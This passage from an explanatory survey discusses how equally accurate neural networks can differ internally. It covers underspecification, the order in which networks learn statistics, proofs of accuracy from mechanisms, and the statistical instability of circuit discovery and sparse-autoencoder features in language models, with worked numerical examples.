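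Whether these are really different algorithms depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract procedure, which narrows down the answer by combining approximate information from several circles. Their argument makes the findings look less arbitrary, but the difference in how the units combine two positions remains, and it matters for predicting the effect of changing a unit.

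### Models that differ outside the test set

The Rashomon effect becomes a practical problem when a model is used in conditions that its test set did not cover. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere.

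In a standard model of epidemics, while almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − γ, where β is the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. Suppose early data show growth of 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5 with γ = 0.3 fit perfectly, and more data from the same early period would not help choose between them. But the model's peak has 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and 9% in the second.

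D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in networks for images, language and medical records. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on altered photographs, such as pixelated ones.

A test on the altered photographs can detect the difference, so these models do not compute the same function. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a more extreme case. Each network in the paper takes a point's coordinates and returns the point's colour, so it draws one picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder produced some of the networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked and letting the program vary them. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by gradient descent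 to draw the same pictures.

The outputs of the Picbreeder networks and the trained networks match almost exactly at every point, so measuring error can't distinguish them, but their hidden units are very different. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, the units divide the picture into meaningful parts, and changing a single weight can open and close the mouth. In the trained network, pieces of the same feature are scattered across many units, and changing one weight tends to distort unrelated parts of the picture.

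Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models are organised as badly, but the experiment does not show this, because its networks are tiny and each one reproduces a single image. It does show that networks with identical outputs can be organised very differently inside, and this difference matters when someone edits the networks or trains them further.

### The order in which networks learn statistics

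Statistical analysis sometimes reveals what a network has learned. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the idea that networks learn to use simple properties of the data before complex ones. The simplest property of a class of images is its mean, the average value of each pixel. The next is its covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics describe combinations of three or more pixels.

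They used two tests, each of which changes the inputs and observes the outputs:

- **Removing complex statistics.** The researchers generate artificial images that have the same mean and covariance as a real class but are otherwise as random as possible. A network that relies only on those two properties should classify them correctly, even though they look like nothing recognisable.
- **Transplanting simple statistics.** The researchers alter real images of one class, as little as possible, until their mean or covariance matches that of another. A network that relies on the transplanted property should assign the altered images to the second class.

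For example, if photographs of cats had an average brightness of 0.4 and photographs of trucks 0.6, brightening every cat photograph by 0.2 would give the two classes the same average brightness, but a person would still see cats.

In both tests, networks behaved early in training as if they relied on the simple statistics. Later they stopped, as they began to use more complex properties. For language models, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues found that the models' early predictions first resembled those from a table of single-token frequencies, then those from a table of pair frequencies. The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied also began by predicting the next token from the current one alone.

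In sparse parity, the simple statistics don't help predict the label. Every bit has a mean of zero and every pair of bits is uncorrelated, both when y = 1 and when y = −1. The two classes first differ in a third-order statistic, the average of xᵢxⱼxₖ, so a network can't lower its loss by learning a simpler pattern first. This agrees with the long plateau that Barak and colleagues observed.

Unlike an error rate, the two tests identify which properties of the input a network is using at a given time. They do not locate the units responsible. A network could use the covariance of an image by comparing pairs of pixels directly or by applying many small filters and combining the results, and it would pass the tests either way.

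### From a mechanism to a guarantee

Knowing a network's mechanism can also support a claim about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list, then tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Running the network on every possible input always gives such a proof, but lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 require 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the count by 64.

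An understanding of the network allows a much shorter proof. The mechanism is that an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies whichever number has the most attention. Consider an idealised version in which each number t receives attention in proportion to e^(5t), and the score for each possible answer is 10 times its share of the attention. The other three numbers are equal to the maximum or at least 1 below it. Each smaller number therefore has at most e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 times the attention of the maximum, and the maximum receives at least

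1/(1 + 3 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.98.

The correct answer's score is at least 9.8 and no other score exceeds 0.2, so the network is correct on all 16.8 million inputs, and the proof did not involve running it on any of them.

A real network's weights only approximate this pattern. A proof must allow for the deviations and, if they are unexplained, assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starts. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the network gave tighter bounds. The unexplained deviations were the main obstacle, because their worst-case effects accumulate from one part of the network to the next.

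If we only want to know a network's average accuracy, testing it on a random sample takes far less computation than the proof. If a network answers 10,000 random test questions correctly, we can be 99% confident that its error rate is below 0.05%, since a network with a higher error rate would have less than a 1% chance of answering them all correctly. Sampling requires no knowledge of the network and works for networks of any size. The proof gives certainty instead of statistical confidence, and its length and tightness measure how well the researchers understand the network. Nobody has yet proved comparable results for a large language model, which would have many more unexplained deviations.

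### Whether language models need more than generalisation theory

*Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses ambiguities of this kind to argue that two language models can have the same or nearly the same test loss and still differ in the behaviour that people care about. A theory that explains only why test loss is low would then not explain why one model is more useful than the other. The paper gives three examples.

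Suppose every training string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt that begins with b breaks this rule and has probability zero, so the training distribution does not determine how to continue it. Two models could both have the lowest possible loss even if only one of them still balances the numbers of a's and b's after such a prompt.

The second is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The relevant prompts may occur in the training data, but rarely. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, lowering the probability of the correct response from 0.999 to 0.001 raises the average loss by only about 7 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small to detect with any realistic test set.

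The third is how readily a model learns from further training, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. For the rectified linear unit described earlier, weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1, but a small gradient step on the same new example would move the output about 50 times as far with the second pair.

The examples are valid objections, but only to one particular use of statistics. An engineer who cares about rare prompts can sample them separately, measure the loss on them and apply the usual theory. One can also estimate expected loss after fine-tuning. But this only works for prompts and tasks that someone has thought of in advance. Finzi and colleagues' bound for language models has a similar restriction.

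Inductive bias is another part of an answer. The preference for simple functions that Andrew Gordon Wilson emphasises may lead a model to keep balancing a's and b's even where the data don't determine the answer. Reizinger and colleagues themselves recommend more research on inductive bias. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether statistical theory can predict such preferences without a close study of particular networks, and less about whether the theory is relevant. So far it has rarely made such predictions. Ji and colleagues, for example, needed interventions as well as complexity estimates to find out what their bracket-closing circuit computed.

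In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets around stars, which it did accurately. Newton's law of gravitation is a simple rule that generates all such paths, so a model that had learned it should have been quick to learn the forces as well. But after the transformer was fine-tuned on examples of those forces, its predictions implied laws that bore little resemblance to Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. It seemed to have learned methods that work for particular kinds of orbit, which its accuracy on orbits had not revealed. This evidence is indirect, because a network might contain the rule in a form that brief fine-tuning cannot reach.

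## Interpretability findings as estimates

A claim that certain attention heads carry out a task also comes from a finite sample. Researchers choose some prompts, measure how much each part of the network matters for them, and keep the parts that matter most, which they call a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that this procedure is an estimator, so researchers should report how much its results vary. When they repeated it on resampled prompts, they often got a substantially different circuit from the same network.

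### How researchers estimate a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a network as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and feedforward blocks. Each edge carries the output of one node to a later one. The graph of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 32,491 edges.

Activation patching measures the importance of one edge for one prompt:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Record a measure of its output, for example the probability it gives to endings above 73 minus the probability it gives to lower ones.
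2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with 1901 in place of 1973, and store the value that each edge carries.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the value on one edge with the stored value.

If Y is the output measure, the score of edge e for clean prompt x and corrupted prompt x′ is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(patched run) − Y(clean run).

If Y falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the score is −0.2. The target of estimation is the average score over all the prompts and corruptions that represent the task:

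μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)].

Researchers estimate μₑ by the mean score in their sample. A selection rule then keeps the edges whose means are largest in absolute value, and usually removes any that no longer lie on a path from input to output. An edge is either in the circuit or not, so a tiny shift in a mean near the cutoff can change the circuit.

By Méloux and colleagues' count, exact patching takes two runs per edge per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the score as

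gradient of Y × (corrupted value − clean value),

with the gradient calculated on the clean prompt. This covers every edge with only two forward runs and one backward run. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted states.

Suppose that Y = tanh(a), and that patching changes a from 3 to 0.

| Method | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Not used | −1.00 |
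| Gradient at the clean value | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Mean of the gradients at the two ends | 0.505 | −1.51 |
| Mean gradient over many points in between | 0.33 | −1.00 |

The clean value is on the flat part of the curve, so the simplest approximation misses almost all of the effect. Averaging over many points is exact in this example, but not in a real network, where many activations change together.

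### How much the circuits varied

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They used three standard tasks: choosing a later year (greater-than), naming the person who receives something (indirect object identification), and making a verb agree with its subject.

To simulate new samples, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each set of prompts and repeated the discovery procedure on each one. They also tried newly generated and paraphrased prompts. They measured circuit similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. If one circuit has edges A, B, C and D and another has A, B, C and E, the index is 3/5 = 0.6, although each circuit shares three-quarters of its edges with the other.

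| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
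| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is not very informative, because nearly all the methods tested selected a single edge for that task. Excluding that score, the mean for resampled prompts is 0.50. For the five task-model pairs with results in every column, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. But two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap resamples of the same size, so the gap between the first two columns is surprising. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama on the indirect object task, the circuit's output disagreed with the full model's on 66% of inputs under resampling but only 15% with new prompts. The sets of prompts may therefore have differed in some other way,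 such as size.

Changing the method could have a larger effect than changing the prompts. For Llama Instruct on the greater-than task, the median circuit across seven settings had 28 edges. Another setting, which combined the scores by their median and used a different replacement value, gave a circuit of ten edges. The two circuits shared three edges, for an index of 3/35, or 0.086. The index was low partly because the circuits differed in size, which limited it to at most 10/28, or 0.36. On the indirect object task, circuits of six and nine edges shared only one, for an index of 0.071. But both of these circuits disagreed with the model on about 69% of inputs, so neither described its behaviour well.

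### Four reasons for disagreement

Here the network is fixed and all the variation comes from the analysis, whereas the two five-unit networks that Geman and colleagues illustrated in 1992 differed because training had given them different weights. Variation from the analysis has several possible causes, which need different remedies.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| An edge really matters more for some prompts than for others | Analyse each kind of prompt separately |
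| The sample of prompts is small | Use more prompts |
| The approximate scores are wrong | Use exact patching or a better approximation |
| Several circuits meet the criteria equally well | Use stricter criteria or more informative interventions |

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks to separate the first cause from the third. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the mean, which suggests that much of the variation is real. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

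These figures help explain why the selection rule is unstable. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1 and 0.9, their scores vary independently, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If each edge's standard deviation is half its mean, a sample of 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 7% of the time. If each standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to 23%, though using 1,000 prompts would reduce it to about 1%. Many edges near a circuit's cutoff may have scores this close together.

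More prompts don't help when the average is misleading. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A circuit based on scores averaged over all the prompts may therefore not describe how the model handles any particular prompt. That circuit could still be stable across samples if each sample contained a similar mix of templates, which may explain why paraphrasing seemed to do little harm in the other study.

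Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem.

They also found that some of the apparent variation comes from how quality is measured. A common measure divides the effect that changing the prompt has on the circuit by the effect it has on the full model, then takes the distance of this ratio from 1. If the effects are 0.45 for the circuit and 0.50 for the full model, the score is 0.1. If they are 0.06 and 0.01, the score is 5, although the absolute difference is 0.05 in both cases. A poor score on one prompt may mean only that changing the prompt had little effect on the full model.

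The last cause, non-identifiability, can remain even with unlimited prompts and exact scores. Resampling may not reveal it, because one method with fixed settings can keep returning the same circuit even when other circuits would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues therefore say that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it.

They recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small reached 0.8. They tested only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with simple rules. Other methods also have to average variable scores and apply a cutoff, so those methods may have similar problems, but this needs testing.

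### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied non-identifiability directly in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates can do this. For example, a network could check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is.

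The researchers listed every circuit in the trained network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then found 45,543 ways to interpret the units in these circuits as logic gates consistent with their activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced a unit's activation with its value from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to the network's units.

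As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

The experiment shows that the criteria are too weak to single out one explanation, and preferring the sparsest circuit did not solve this. Many circuits can meet them because reproducing XOR requires the right answer for only four combinations of bits, apart from small amounts of noise. Some of these circuits may differ by a single edge, so the counts do not mean that a network runs thousands of algorithms.

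It is less clear how far the result extends to large models. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, but that task is also very simple. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

### Explanations of random networks

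In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, describes a similar result in a language model. They gave 300 film-review sentences to an untrained copy of BERT with random weights and tested whether the main components of its activations in each layer were correlated with the sentiment of the sentences. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, but about 30 out of 600 such tests would be significant by chance.

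Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations, but another result is harder to dismiss. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, predicted sentiment from the random network better than chance. A random network can still preserve information about which words a sentence contains, and the probe can learn which words are positive, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that BERT computes sentiment.

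The remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights and use the results as the baseline. If a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network and 70% accurate on random ones, where guessing would give 50%, then training adds 15 percentage points, not 35. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, for probes, this kind of test removed some false discoveries and made others look much smaller.

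Randomising a single layer, rather than the whole network, would help show whether a result depends on what that layer learned. Shuffling the labels would show how well a probe can do by fitting noise. None of these tests, including full randomisation, can establish that an explanation is unique, because a trained network may differ clearly from a random one and still have several good explanations.

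### Tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
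- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
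| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing documentation for code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant violation, which is more likely when there are few examples. The failures are therefore more informative. They show that the discovered circuits were incomplete or contained unnecessary edges, but not that the circuits were meaningless. Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits and concluded that they were far from random. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

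### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look inside a network. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train an autoencoder to represent the network's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features appear to have clear meanings. Some researchers hope such a list could include every feature a model uses, and so help them check that the model is safe.

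Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the list of features is unique. They trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. Each feature has one direction for reading the activations and another for reconstructing them. Feature order is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one match between two lists, once for each direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matches paired it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular).

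Two autoencoders trained with different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

The unmatched features had less accurate descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder can therefore miss meaningful features that another would find.

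The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of features increased. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the active features, was more consistent than the newer type, which allows a fixed number to be active. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of the older type had found that they shared over 90% of their features. Consistency alone is not a reason to prefer the older type, since a method can reliably find the same incomplete list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, and that other divisions are possible.

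### More stable ways to find circuits

Improving the scores can reduce variation. EAP-IG gives every point between the clean and corrupted prompts the same weight, even if an activation changes mostly near one end. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 5. Equal weights give a score of ½ × (1 + 5) = 3. Weighting by the change in activation gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is the correct change if the gradient is constant within each step.

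They tested the method on four models by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. The circuits generally overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about as well.

Another approach is to keep only the edges that survive resampling. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing method on 1,000 random subsets of the data and count how often it selects each component. With a threshold of 95%, a component selected in 98% of the runs goes into the circuit, while one selected in 60% does not. If the subsets omit each example with probability 0.6, these decisions provably stay the same when someone adds, removes or replaces any one example. Omitting more of the data can give a stronger guarantee, but leaves the method fewer examples in each run.

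On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the stable circuits were as accurate as the best ones from EAP-IG, with 38% to 75% fewer edges. They were still much larger than most of Méloux and colleagues' circuits, which had about 20 edges. The indirect object circuit kept about 13% of the model's edges, which would be roughly 4,000. Some of the instability in the earlier results may therefore come from forcing a distributed computation into a very small circuit.

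Anani and colleagues also report large gains for image classifiers, but these are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the stable circuits were right 94% of the time. However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of the one class it was for. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on images of crocodiles, so high accuracy on this test does not show that a circuit reproduces what the full network does.

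Stability under changes to the data also does not resolve non-identifiability. The guarantee applies to one discovery method, and another method might find a different circuit that is just as stable.

### When different circuits may agree

Two circuits with few edges in common may describe the same function. Suppose head A influences head C both directly and through head B. One method might keep the edge from A to C, and another might keep the edges from A to B and from B to C. The Jaccard index would be zero, although both methods correctly found that information passes from A to C.

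Méloux and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small include a possible case. On the indirect object task, two methods found circuits of 20 and 5 edges that shared only one edge, but the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 11% and 10% of inputs. Similar accuracy does not prove that the circuits work in the same way, as the different algorithms for modular addition show. Researchers would need to find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results.

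Some edges may also recur when the rest of a circuit changes. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and the method together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits were far from random selections. But only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a few in more than 80%. The most common edge, found in 91.5% of them, ran from the feedforward block of the second-to-last layer to the output. These frequencies support the claim that certain edges usually matter, but they give much less support to any particular complete circuit.

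Interventions can confirm a finding that looks fragile under resampling. If two edges carry the same information and have almost equal scores, a method may choose one in some samples and the other in the rest. Blocking both on new prompts could still show that the model depends on that information. Ji and colleagues obtained this kind of evidence when they removed directions from their bracket-closing circuit.

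Such a test is most convincing on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit, for the same reason that a network needs a separate test set. A negative result is harder to interpret because other pathways can compensate when researchers disable a component, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes. A positive result shows that the component contributes to the behaviour under the conditions tested, but the network may have other ways to produce the same output.
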